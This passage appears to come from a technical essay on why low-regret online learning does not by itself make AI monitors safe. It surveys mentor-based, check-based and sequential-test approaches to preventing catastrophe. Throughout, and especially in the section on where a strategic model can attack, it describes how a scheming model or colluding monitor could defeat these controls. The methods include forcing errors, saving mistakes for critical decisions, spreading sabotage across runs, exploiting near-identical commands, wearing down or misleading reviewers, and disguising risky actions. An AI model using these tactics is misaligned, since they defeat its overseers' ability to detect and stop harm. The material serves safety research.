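The label-budget guarantee therefore holds again if the model can neither foresee which actions will be audited nor influence the verdict. To prevent it from foreseeing audits, the operator can decide at random whether to audit an action after the model has committed to it, giving every action a known, positive probability of being audited. A random number generator the model can't read is enough. Preventing influence is harder, because the auditor has to reach the right verdict whatever the model has done to the evidence. If the model writes the logs the auditor relies on, or can delete a file before anyone looks at it, auditing more often will only produce more wrong labels.

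## Why a small average loss does not rule out a catastrophe

Even if the monitor learns the truth about every action promptly and without errors, its regret guarantee covers only the total loss over the year, and one action can matter more than all the others together. A catastrophe is a single loss so large or irreversible that good behaviour in other rounds cannot offset it.

### A bound counted in catastrophes

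Hedge's bound scales with the largest possible loss, so if a single action could be catastrophic, one unit of loss must represent a catastrophe. The year's bound of 1,073 units then permits up to 1,073 more catastrophes than the best threshold would have allowed.

Changing the length of the period does not let the bound rule out a catastrophe. After a single round, the bound on total regret is $\sqrt{\ln 10/2}$, or about 1.07, which exceeds the loss from one catastrophe. After 100 million rounds, the bound on total regret is 10,730, even though the bound on average regret has fallen to about 0.0001 per round.

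AdaHedge, which did much better when harm was rare, has the same problem. Suppose only one action in the year could be catastrophic and every other loss is negligible. With ten thresholds, AdaHedge's bound is then about 6.6 units, more than six times the loss from that one catastrophe.

A fixed rule can have a better guarantee than either algorithm. If a catastrophe is as bad as a million ordinary harmful actions, flagging everything for a year loses as much as 10,000 of those actions would, which is 1% of a catastrophe. An operator who sees more than a 1% chance that any laxer threshold would let a catastrophe through this year should flag everything, and doesn't need a learning algorithm to decide that.

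### When one threshold is never wrong

The guarantee is much stronger if one of the ten thresholds makes no mistakes all year. The monitor can then discard each threshold as soon as it errs. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, describe the halving algorithm, which has two steps in each round:

1. Let the remaining thresholds vote on whether to flag the action, and follow the majority.
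2. On learning the truth, discard every threshold that voted wrongly.

Whenever the monitor errs, at least half of the remaining thresholds voted wrongly and drop out. Ten thresholds become at most five after the first mistake, two after the second, and one after the third. That last threshold is the perfect one, so the monitor makes at most three mistakes however long it runs. With $N$ thresholds, the limit is $\log_2 N$, rounded down.

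An adversary can force all three mistakes. In each round it chooses an action whose score divides the remaining thresholds as evenly as possible, then makes the action harmful if the monitor will allow it and harmless if the monitor will flag it. A model can predict the monitor's decision because the vote is deterministic. If the monitor allows the action when the vote is tied, all three mistakes can be harmful actions that it failed to flag.

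Following the majority makes sense when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When a miss could be a catastrophe, the monitor should flag an action if any remaining threshold would flag it. It then never misses a harmful action, because the perfect threshold is never eliminated. Each false alarm eliminates at least one threshold, so the monitor can raise at most nine false alarms, for a total loss of 0.09 units. This is a cautious version of a rule that Sutherland and Hu call Consistent, which follows any threshold that has made no mistakes so far and errs at most $N-1$ times.

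The cautious rule can raise many false alarms when there are many possible thresholds. Scores with six decimal places, for example, allow about a million thresholds. Halving then makes at most 19 mistakes, but the cautious rule could raise a false alarm on nearly every action of the year. Sutherland and Hu show that an adversary can force a mistake in every round when the thresholds form a continuous range.

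The argument also depends on the list containing a perfect threshold. No threshold is perfect if even one harmful action scores lower than a harmless one. This happens in the running example, where even the good threshold makes both kinds of mistake. Without a perfect threshold, the cautious rule is unsafe, because a false alarm on a high-scoring harmless action eliminates the strict thresholds that would have caught a lower-scoring harmful one.

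### Saving errors for the decisions that matter

Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control* shows how a predictor can have a good total score and still make bad predictions when they matter. Suppose a predictor is guaranteed to do at least as well in total as any strategy a human could carry out. It is also far better than any human at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people. It gains a point relative to the human each time it predicts the detail correctly, and loses a point when someone relies on it for an important decision and its prediction is completely wrong. If trivial details outnumber important decisions, the predictor can get every important decision wrong and still meet its guarantee.

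A monitor could do the same in the running example. The good threshold loses 30 units, of which 9.2 come from its 920 false alarms. A monitor that avoided all of these false alarms could let nine more harmful actions through, at 0.99 units each, and still lose slightly less than the threshold. It would have no regret, even if those nine were the most damaging actions of the year. Unlike a fixed threshold, a monitor that is itself a capable language model might be able to plan this, if its goal were to help the monitored model succeed.

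Giving important decisions more weight in the loss does not solve this, because the worst-case bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Christiano proposes changing the comparator instead, so that the predictor must do nearly as well as any simple elaboration of itself, such as a human who can consult it but uses ordinary judgement for important decisions. A predictor that gives up points to answer important questions wrongly fails this test, because that human would do much better. For a monitor, one elaboration might be "follow the monitor, except that a person decides about any action involving passwords". Swap regret is a limited form of the same idea, in which the elaboration can depend on the threshold the monitor chose but not on the action.

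Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying" and notes that the behaviour it is meant to exclude would be very unnatural for a predictor. The approach also fails when there are few important decisions. If a monitor had regret of at most 27 units against the elaboration with passwords, it could not reserve 28 errors for important decisions, but it could still reserve nine. If one decision matters more than all the others but the loss counts it as a single unit, getting it wrong adds less than one unit of regret.

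### Regret and the worst moment can disagree

Control theory offers an exact example of the difference between a good total and a tolerable worst case. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a system described by one number, its distance $x_t$ from a target:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The controller chooses the correction $u_t$, and an adversary chooses a disturbance $w_t$ between −1 and 1. The number $a$ is fixed, but the controller knows only that it lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. If $a$ is larger than 1, any deviation grows unless the controller corrects it.

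Ho proves that the smallest peak deviation a controller can guarantee is $1+\Delta$. The optimal controller tracks which values of $a$ fit the data so far and acts as if the true value were in the middle of that range. It never disturbs the system to learn more.

This controller can have very high regret. Take $\Delta = 5$, so that it guarantees a peak of at most 6. Suppose $a$ is actually 1, and the adversary pushes the system to 1/6 in the first step and then does nothing. Every value of $a$ from −5 to 5 still fits the data, because a disturbance could explain any difference. The controller keeps acting as if $a$ were 0 and makes no correction, so the system stays at 1/6 forever. A controller that knew $a$ would have returned the system to 0 at once. If the loss is the size of the deviation, regret is about 167,000 after a million steps, although the deviation was never larger than 1/6.

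If we add deliberate jolts to the same controller at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last, the jolts reveal $a$ very accurately. If the loss counts only the steps in which the deviation is noticeably above 1, each jolt adds at most 3 to regret. A million steps include 19 jolts, so total regret is at most 57 plus a constant for the time before the controller has learned $a$. But the peak deviation has no limit, because the jolts keep growing.

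| Measure | Optimal controller | Controller with jolts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst peak | $1+\Delta$ | No limit |
| Regret, counting large deviations | Stays bounded | Grows as $\log T$ |
| Regret, adding up all deviations | Grows as $T$ | Grows as $\sqrt{T}$ |

In the last row, the jolts grow as the square root of time. Either controller can have the lower regret, depending on how the operator counts losses, but the one without jolts always has the lower peak. Ho concludes that regret cannot certify safety, because a controller can average out rare disasters.

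The system is far simpler than an AI agent. Ho does not argue that experimenting is always harmful, and the best controller may experiment under other objectives. Still, monitoring involves a similar choice. A monitor that flags everything misses nothing, but its regret grows linearly, by about 9,970 units a year. One that occasionally flags less to see what the model does may have much lower regret, but each time it gives the model a chance to do something irreversible.

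### What low regret leaves out in a risk monitor

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) draws a similar distinction for a proposed system that monitors deployed AI. The system rates the risk from a model's data, hardware and algorithms, and intervenes to keep each rating within a budget. It uses gradient descent to adjust its rule for intervening, repeatedly changing the rule's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. If the losses are convex, meaning their graph has no separate valleys where gradient descent could get stuck, regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

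Banerjee and Raju use this to bound how far the ratings exceed their budgets on average. They warn that low regret does not bound the rate of dangerous false negatives, in which the rating stays within its budget while the true risk exceeds it. The loss depends on CENTRY's ratings, how poorly it predicted the model's behaviour, and the costs of intervening. Sabotage that leaves all of these unchanged adds nothing to regret. They write that inferring safety from low regret would require assumptions connecting the ratings to true risk, and a comparator that itself reduces risk effectively.

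A separate result in the same paper shows how hard it would be to guarantee that no dangerous false negative occurs. Even if all ratings stay within budget, an operator has to add up the probabilities of a dangerous false negative over every component and every round. By this calculation, 95% confidence that none occurs in a million rounds with three components requires a probability of about one in 60 million per component per round. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 180 million independent trials without a failure.

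### The low-stakes condition

A small average loss is enough if no single decision matters much. Christiano makes this precise by defining $U_t(y)$ as the expected value of the future if an AI system makes decision $y$ in round $t$ and behaves well in every later round. The $\rho$ in the low-stakes target, $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, is the largest difference that one decision can make to $U_t$.

Because $U_t$ includes later consequences, the condition excludes lock-in as well as immediate disasters. In the earlier example, allowing the account on an uncovered server adds only 0.99 units to external regret. Under Christiano's definition, the same decision makes a difference of nearly a million units, so $\rho$ is nearly a million and the target is useless.

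The argument compares the system's actual decisions $y_t$ with the decisions $y_t^*$ of a well-behaved system. Imagine starting with a year of good decisions and replacing them with the actual ones, one at a time from the beginning. The total shortfall is then the sum of the changes:

$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

The terms telescope because the value after the actual decision in round $t$, assuming good behaviour afterwards, equals the value of making the good decision in round $t+1$. Each term is at most $\rho$ and depends on how the system decides in one round. This reduces the long-term problem to an ordinary online learning problem, and if the losses are convex, gradient descent keeps the sum to order $\rho\sqrt{T}$. Christiano works this out for a delay of one round and expects a delay of $k$ rounds to multiply the bound by about $k$.

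Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not apply to them. Christiano responds that if gradient descent fails to find good parameters, well-behaved and badly behaved models should both perform worse. The appropriate comparator is then the best model that training can find. This comparison is reasonable only if a well-behaved model is about as easy to find as a badly behaved one, which Christiano thinks any satisfactory alignment method has to establish anyway.

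The argument also assumes that the developer can calculate $U_t$ exactly. Christiano acknowledges that this is impossible, since some decisions have consequences that take years to appear. He instead adopts the weaker goal of doing as well in expectation as a well-behaved system, given what is known at the time.

The product $\rho k$ is the damage a system can do before it learns from new data, and operators can often estimate it. Suppose an agent pays invoices of up to \$1,000, makes 2,740 payments a day, and receives one update a day. Each wrong payment is a minor loss, but up to \$2.74 million could be paid wrongly before the next update. A daily limit of \$50,000 would reduce this maximum by a factor of about 55. Running 1,000 copies of the agent without a shared limit would instead raise the original maximum to \$2.74 billion.

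### A safety case that tolerates some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes condition to a specific deployment. In a safety case, developers present evidence that a system will not cause serious harm in its planned use and explain why that evidence is sufficient. This one covers an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The paper focuses on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results.

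The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The hope is that honest answers win when both sides argue well. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
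3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Claim 3 relies on online training. The developers use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they retrain the agent every $k$ steps. For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and argue that effective sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions within a single run.

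Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance that sabotage succeeds in a run is about one in nine million when sabotage requires ten errors, and 63% when it requires only one. But a scheming agent's errors would not be independent. An average error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 such runs permits 1,000 errors, enough for every action in one run to be an error. The limit on the error rate therefore has to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues note that the runs must also be isolated, because otherwise the agent could spread the sabotage over several of them.

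They also give a version of the conclusion as a regret bound, of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The first term is Christiano's target. The second reflects mistakes that remain even when the agent plays the debate game almost perfectly, and more training of the same kind does not remove them. If $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1%, this term allows the equivalent of 1,000 worst-case decisions in a million. That may be acceptable if the worst decision wastes an hour of computing time, but not if it lets the agent escape from the data centre.

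When a few errors could be disastrous, claim 4 is false by definition, and claim 3 fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be in this situation. They suggest using debate to check many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which might make claim 3 hold but would only partly fix claim 4. They do not think current techniques make the overall argument strong, even for low-stakes deployments. One major gap is that there is no reliable way to tell whether a model is deliberately avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

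A deployment can also stop being low-stakes after it has begun. Buhl and colleagues point out that online training might make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than the developers estimated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, which use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Under the debate proposal, developers would partly address this by continuing to train and evaluate the agent during deployment, but they would also have to keep re-estimating $Z$.

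### Which harms can be averaged

Most of the harm AI agents do arguably comes from mistakes that each do limited damage and that someone can usually fix. For example, agents waste reviewers' time, introduce bugs and send emails to the wrong people. For harm of this kind, the total is what matters, so a monitor with low regret is a sensible choice.

Even if most harmful actions do little damage, a few may cause most of the loss. Suppose a model takes 100 harmful actions in a year, of which 99 do 1 unit of damage each and one does 10,000. A monitor that catches the 99 smaller ones but misses the largest has a detection rate of 99%, yet it prevents only about 1% of the damage.

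Whether an average is good enough depends on the harm and on the operator's precautions:

| Harm | Damage from one action | Can the operator undo it? | Is a low average loss enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in code that people test before release | Small | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks of single customer records | Small | No | Yes, if the operator finds out and counts each leak |
| Deletion of a database | Large | With backups | Only with backups |
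| Many slight distortions of research results | Small | If someone notices | Only if someone notices in time |
| Theft of a model's weights | Very large | No | No |

Some harm is irreversible but happens in small steps, as when single records leak. The operator cannot take back a leaked record, but can count the leaks and tighten the monitor before there are many. Distorted research results are more troubling. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, a situation can get worse through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. The online learning argument then fails because feedback is lacking, however small each loss is.

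The reply therefore holds for harms that are small, visible and either reversible or few enough to tolerate before the next update. Operators can bring more harms into this category with backups, spending limits and restricted permissions.

A small average loss does not rule out theft of a model's weights, because one successful attempt is enough. If a monitor catches each attempt with 99% probability and a model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To bring this below 1%, the monitor would have to catch 99.99% of attempts. If the operator instead shuts the model down as soon as the monitor catches an attempt, a 99% detection rate keeps the chance of theft at about 1%.

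## Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help or paying for checks

A monitor that learns by trial and error has to let a catastrophe happen before it can learn to prevent one. It can avoid this if someone tells it what to do, or if it can examine an action before the action takes effect. Researchers have built algorithms on both ideas, and some limit the total risk over a deployment.

### The chance of getting through the year

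Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change the learner's objective to the product of its payoffs. The payoff in each round, $\mu_t$, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far, so the product is the probability of getting through all the rounds without one.

The learner never sees these payoffs, because a log shows whether a catastrophe occurred and not how likely it was. Instead, it can ask a mentor, such as an expert reviewer, who follows a fixed rule and shows what that rule decides for the current action. If the mentor decides $m_t$ in round $t$ and the learner decides $a_t$, the learner's regret is

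$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(m_t) \;-\; \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t).$$

A regret of 0.01 means the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1% lower than the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just regret per round, to tend to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero. The algorithm's settings depend on the planned number of rounds, so a longer deployment requires more caution from the start.

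A monitor with low regret can still be unsafe if its mentor is unsafe. If each of a mentor's decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe over a million decisions is 63%, and a monitor with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

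### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, without further assumptions, if an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero in some environments. This is true even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

A version of their construction shows how small risks add up. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each action, the actions are spread evenly over that range, and the range is divided into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one decision, allowing or blocking, is safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 40,000 in the middle. Knowing which decision is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe decision in any other.

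A monitor that asks 10,000 questions in a year learns the safe decision in at most half the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it decides wrongly in about 250,000 rounds. Each wrong decision has an average chance of one in 80,000 of causing a catastrophe, and these risks add up to about 3.1 over the year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is therefore $e^{-3.1}$, or about 4%.

In this example, blocking is sometimes the dangerous decision. If blocking were always safe, a monitor could avoid catastrophe without a mentor by blocking everything. The negative result matters when an interruption can do serious harm, for instance when an agent is halfway through a database migration or controls physical equipment.

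### Asking about unfamiliar actions

The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the mentor's decision about one action is nearly as safe for a similar action. If a doctor says that a patient can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot in the same place. Formally, let $x$ and $x'$ be two actions, each described by $n$ numbers, and let $\pi$ be the mentor's rule. Then

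$$\big|\,\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for some constant $L$, which limits how sharply risk can change between similar actions.

The second assumption is that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of rules that a learner could learn online if catastrophes were impossible. A class with finite Littlestone dimension meets this assumption even if the model can choose any action. Finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, is enough if the actions are "smooth", meaning the model chooses only a probability distribution over actions and cannot concentrate it too heavily on any small region. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of actions that the rules can divide into "allow" and "block" in every possible way.

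The algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar actions:

1. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every candidate rule that would have decided differently.
2. In the other rounds, let Hedge pick a rule and apply it to the action.
3. Look for a similar earlier action on which the mentor made the same decision. If there is none, ask the mentor, follow the answer and record it.
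4. If there is one, follow the rule that Hedge picked.

Hedge limits how often the monitor disagrees with the mentor, and step 3 limits the danger of each disagreement. With one feature ($n=1$), $L=1$ and a million rounds, the monitor makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most about one in 10,000, so total regret is about 0.01. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. The monitor asks about 100,000 questions at random and 10,000 about unfamiliar actions, or about 300 a day over the year. Answering them is a lot of work for reviewers, but it gives a meaningful limit on the year's total risk, which Hedge alone can't do.

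The guarantee weakens quickly as the description of an action gets longer, because the number of examples needed to have one close to every possible action grows exponentially. With ten features, the same calculation gives a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions. Getting regret down to 0.01 would take $10^{42}$ rounds, and a realistic description of a shell command would need far more than ten features.

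### Doing useful work when mistakes are permanent

An agent that avoids catastrophe but accomplishes nothing is of limited value. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also earns rewards in an environment where some actions are irreversible. It measures regret by comparing the agent with the mentor when both start from the same situation and each then faces the consequences of its own decisions. So, as with policy regret, all the later damage from one early mistake counts against the agent.

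The algorithm is essentially the same. Because it never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore treat any departure from where the mentor would have ended up as a kind of catastrophe. Such a departure reduces reward by at most one unit in each remaining round, so total regret is at most about $T$ times the catastrophe regret. Since the catastrophe regret tends to zero, total regret grows more slowly than $T$.

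Both regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 with one feature and 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and suggest that data collected before deployment could reduce the number of questions. Earlier regret guarantees that relied on outside help assumed a finite number of possible situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one. A guarantee for an agent that rarely repeats a command in the same circumstances needs something like local generalization.

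The algorithm also has to measure the distance between actions perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied this kind of detection widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for agents, where the safety risks are greatest.

### Checking an action before it takes effect

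An idea of Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, replaces the mentor with checks. In each round, the monitor picks a threshold and decides whether to pay for a check. A check reveals the value of the action and its risk of catastrophe and prevents any harm, but the monitor earns nothing in that round. Without a check, the monitor receives a payoff that it doesn't see:

$$R - \frac{C}{\tau},$$

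where $R$, between 0 and 1, is the value of the work, $C$ is the probability of catastrophe, and $\tau$ is a very small number that sets the operator's tolerance for risk. If $\tau = 10^{-12}$, a certain catastrophe is as bad as losing a trillion rounds of the most valuable work. Running EXP3 directly on these payoffs would be useless, since its regret bound would also grow by a factor of a trillion.

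The solution is to cap the penalty at some number $z$, so that the algorithm learns from $R - \min(C/\tau,\, z)$, and to check risky actions more often. The probability of a check must be at least

$$\min\left(\frac{C}{z\tau},\, 1\right),$$

and never below a fixed base rate. If the risk is above $z\tau$, the monitor always checks, so it never incurs the part of the penalty that the cap leaves out. If the risk is lower, the cap makes no difference. EXP3 can therefore learn safely from the capped payoffs, provided it divides what it observes in each check by the probability of that check.

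For a million rounds, the analysis sets $z$ to 10 and the base rate to 10%, which gives about 100,000 checks. Risky actions add at most about 100,000 more, ignoring constants. To see why, suppose one threshold never carries any risk. EXP3 does nearly as well as that threshold, so its total penalty can't be much greater than the total value of the work, which is at most a million units. Each unit of penalty adds a tenth of a check.

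Both regret and the number of checks grow as $T^{5/6}$, whatever $\tau$ is. A rate of $T^{2/3}$, as in hard partial-monitoring games, might be possible. With ten thresholds, the constants bring the regret bound above a million units, the most a monitor could lose by checking every action and getting no work done.

The limit on catastrophes is much better. No unchecked action has a risk above $z\tau$, so the total risk over a million rounds is at most $10^7\tau$, or one in 100,000 if $\tau = 10^{-12}$. The monitor has to decide whether to check before $C$ is known, so this protection depends on risk estimates that are never too low, not on learning. The estimates also can't be too high overall, or the monitor will check nearly everything.

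### An agent that expects the worst from anything new

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build caution into the agent rather than into a separate monitor. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

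The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and potentially a great deal to lose. The agent behaves as follows:

1. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward.
2. If its expected future reward falls to −1 or lower, it lets a trusted mentor act for one step.
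3. At step $t$, it also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for a period whose length grows with the logarithm of $t$.

The random handovers let the agent learn from its mentors without exploring by itself. For an agent that looks about ten steps ahead, they take up at most about 345,000 of the first million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor. Among the first $T$ steps, the number where the agent's expected future reward is noticeably lower than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

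The safety guarantee covers any event that a short computer program can recognise. If the program is $K$ bits long and $L$ is at least $2^{K+c}$, for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on the event, the agent never causes the event through its own choices until a mentor has done so. This is because "rewards collapse forever once this event happens" takes only a slightly longer program to describe than the event itself, so the agent gives this possibility a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$. If $L is large enough, even that small probability makes the expected outcome disastrous, so the mentor takes over.

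Strengthening one of these guarantees greatly weakens the other. If an event takes 20 bits to describe, less than three characters of text, and we ignore $c$, then $L$ has to be about a million. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall against its mentors includes a term of about $6L^2T^{2/3}$. Since the total can never exceed $T$, the bound becomes informative only after about $3 \times 10^{38}$ steps. A useful description of "copies the model's weights to an outside server" would be much longer than 20 bits.

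Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If its mentors can't achieve some superhuman result, the agent may not be able to either. It could also build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Some operators have no mentor but have a rule they trust, such as the strictest threshold. COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm by Hu and colleagues, keeps regret against such a baseline to order $\log^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 191, ignoring constant factors.

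The algorithm mixes the baseline with Hedge. Suppose it starts by giving Hedge a regret budget of 100 units and about 1% of the weight. If Hedge falls 100 units behind the baseline, the mixture falls only about 1 unit behind it. If the baseline falls more than 200 units behind the best threshold while Hedge stays within its budget, Hedge has beaten the baseline by about 100 units, and the mixture has beaten it by about 1. The algorithm then doubles Hedge's weight, since past gains can offset the larger possible loss. If Hedge exceeds its budget, the algorithm at least doubles the budget and starts again with a small weight on Hedge.

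This guarantee holds against any adaptive model. Hu and colleagues need their limit on adaptivity only for their bound against the best threshold. In a test on US share prices from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to a fund that tracks the whole market, while ordinary Hedge fell well behind.

Like other bounds on external regret, this one can permit many catastrophes if one unit of loss represents a catastrophe, and it doesn't account for how the model would have behaved if the baseline had been used from the start. COMPASS-Hedge also requires the loss that every threshold would have incurred. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that if a learner sees only its own losses, constant regret against a single fixed option forces regret proportional to $T$ against some other option. One of their motivating examples is content moderation, with a strict filter as the baseline and human moderators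 who audit a sample of posts. This example doesn't really meet the requirement, because each audit shows which classifiers were right about that post but not which were right about posts outside the sample.

### Where a strategic model can attack

Local generalization depends on the environment and on how the monitor describes actions, so a model can't make the assumption false by behaving differently. But the model can search for cases where the assumption already fails. Suppose the monitor compares commands by their text. Uploading a file to the company's backup server then looks almost identical to uploading it to an address that differs by one letter, though the mentor would allow the first and block the second. Ordinary work rarely produces such a pair, so the assumption would appear to hold in a test on past logs, yet a model trying to steal data needs only one such pair. Plaut and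 colleagues point out that a better description would put cases with very different risks far apart. Such a description is much harder to find when a model is searching for exceptions than it is for X-rays.

The smoothness condition restricts the model's behaviour directly, and a model violates it if it can issue one exact command whenever it chooses. Even a monitor that only applies a threshold to a continuous score needs this condition for the main theorem to cover it, because the class of all such thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension. Limiting the monitor to a list of ten thresholds removes the need for smoothness, but the theorem then requires the mentor to decide exactly as one of the ten would, which a human reviewer who knows things the score doesn't capture will not do.

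A model can also influence the mentor. Plaut and colleagues treat the mentor's decision as a fixed function of the action's description. In practice, a reviewer may get tired from answering 300 questions a day, come to trust a model that has behaved well for months, or believe its misleading explanation. The model can add to the workload by issuing many harmless but unfamiliar commands. A theft that both the monitor and the mentor would allow adds nothing to the monitor's regret.

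Ebtekar and Cohen require less of their mentors, who have to avoid causing a catastrophe but don't have to recognise every dangerous action. But a mentor takes over a situation that others have created, and someone could prepare a script so that the mentor's routine next step completes the harm. A mentor also weakens the agent's aversion to a catastrophe by doing something harmless that fits the same short description, because the harmless act sets a precedent. The guarantee applies only to an agent that maximises expected reward under Ebtekar and Cohen's prior, so it doesn't cover a trained model with different aims.

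The risk estimate is the easiest part of Taylor's approach for a model to exploit. If a model makes a catastrophic action look safe, the monitor checks it only at the base rate of 10%, so the action gets through nine times out of ten. The proof assumes that catastrophic actions never look safe. A model can also benefit from making harmless actions look dangerous, because this uses up checks and puts pressure on the operator to lower the estimates.

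Whether a safe action exists depends mainly on the environment. If a model can affect the world only through actions that the monitor can block, blocking everything is safe unless an interruption itself does harm. A model might later remove that option by gaining access elsewhere or by starting a process that is dangerous to stop, but it would first have to get an action past the monitor. Before deployment, operators can examine permissions and rehearse a shutdown, but they can't verify how reliable a reviewer or a risk estimate will be once the model starts trying to fool it.

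## Sequential tests that stop the model

A monitor can also keep a running total of harm and end the deployment if it gets too high. The operator sets a reference rate, which is the highest rate of harm they expect from a well-behaved model, and a sequential test collects evidence that the true rate is higher. When the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor stops the model permanently, whereas an error-rate controller would only tighten the monitor's threshold. The test has to run for as long as the model does, because a test that ends before deployment cannot bound what the model does afterwards.

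In the running example, the reference rate $p_0$ is 0.0001, or 100 harmful actions in a million. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a model that keeps to this rate.

### Betting against the reference rate

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each round at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were exactly $p_0$. If the gambler wins a lot of money, the harm rate is probably not $p_0$.

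The best bet depends on the rate the gambler suspects. For a suspected rate $r$, it multiplies the gambler's money by

$$\frac{r}{p_0} \;\text{ after a harmful action, and by }\; \frac{1-r}{1-p_0} \;\text{ after a harmless one.}$$

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome at rate $r$ divided by its probability at rate $p_0$. If the true rate is $r$, no other bet makes the logarithm of the money grow faster on average. If the gambler suspects that the rate of harm is twice the reference rate, each harmful action doubles the money and each harmless one reduces it by about 0.01%. Ten thousand actions then turn 1 unit into 0.74 if one is harmful, and into 5.9 if four are.

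Suppose the next action is harmful with probability $q$, given everything that has happened so far. The gambler's money is then multiplied on average by

$$1 + \frac{(q-p_0)(r-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

This is at most 1 whenever $q \le p_0$, so the gambler never expects to gain against a well-behaved model. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a supermartingale. The rounds don't have to be independent, and $q$ may change from one action to the next as long as it stays at or below $p_0$.

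By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. If a gambler's money follows such a process and they go home on reaching 100 units, their expected money is at most 1 unit at any time. A chance of more than 1% of reaching 100 would by itself bring that expectation above 1. An operator who stops the model when the money reaches 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment, however often they look.

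Ordinary statistical tests lose their false-alarm guarantee if people check the results repeatedly. If an operator expects 100 harmful actions in a year and counts them once, at the end, an alarm threshold of 125 keeps the false-alarm rate below 1%. Applying a test designed for a single look every week would raise that rate, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

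Ville's inequality is not always tight. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a fixed number of rounds can sometimes use a threshold below $1/\alpha$, although the guarantee may then fail if monitoring continues past that number.

### Which rate to bet on

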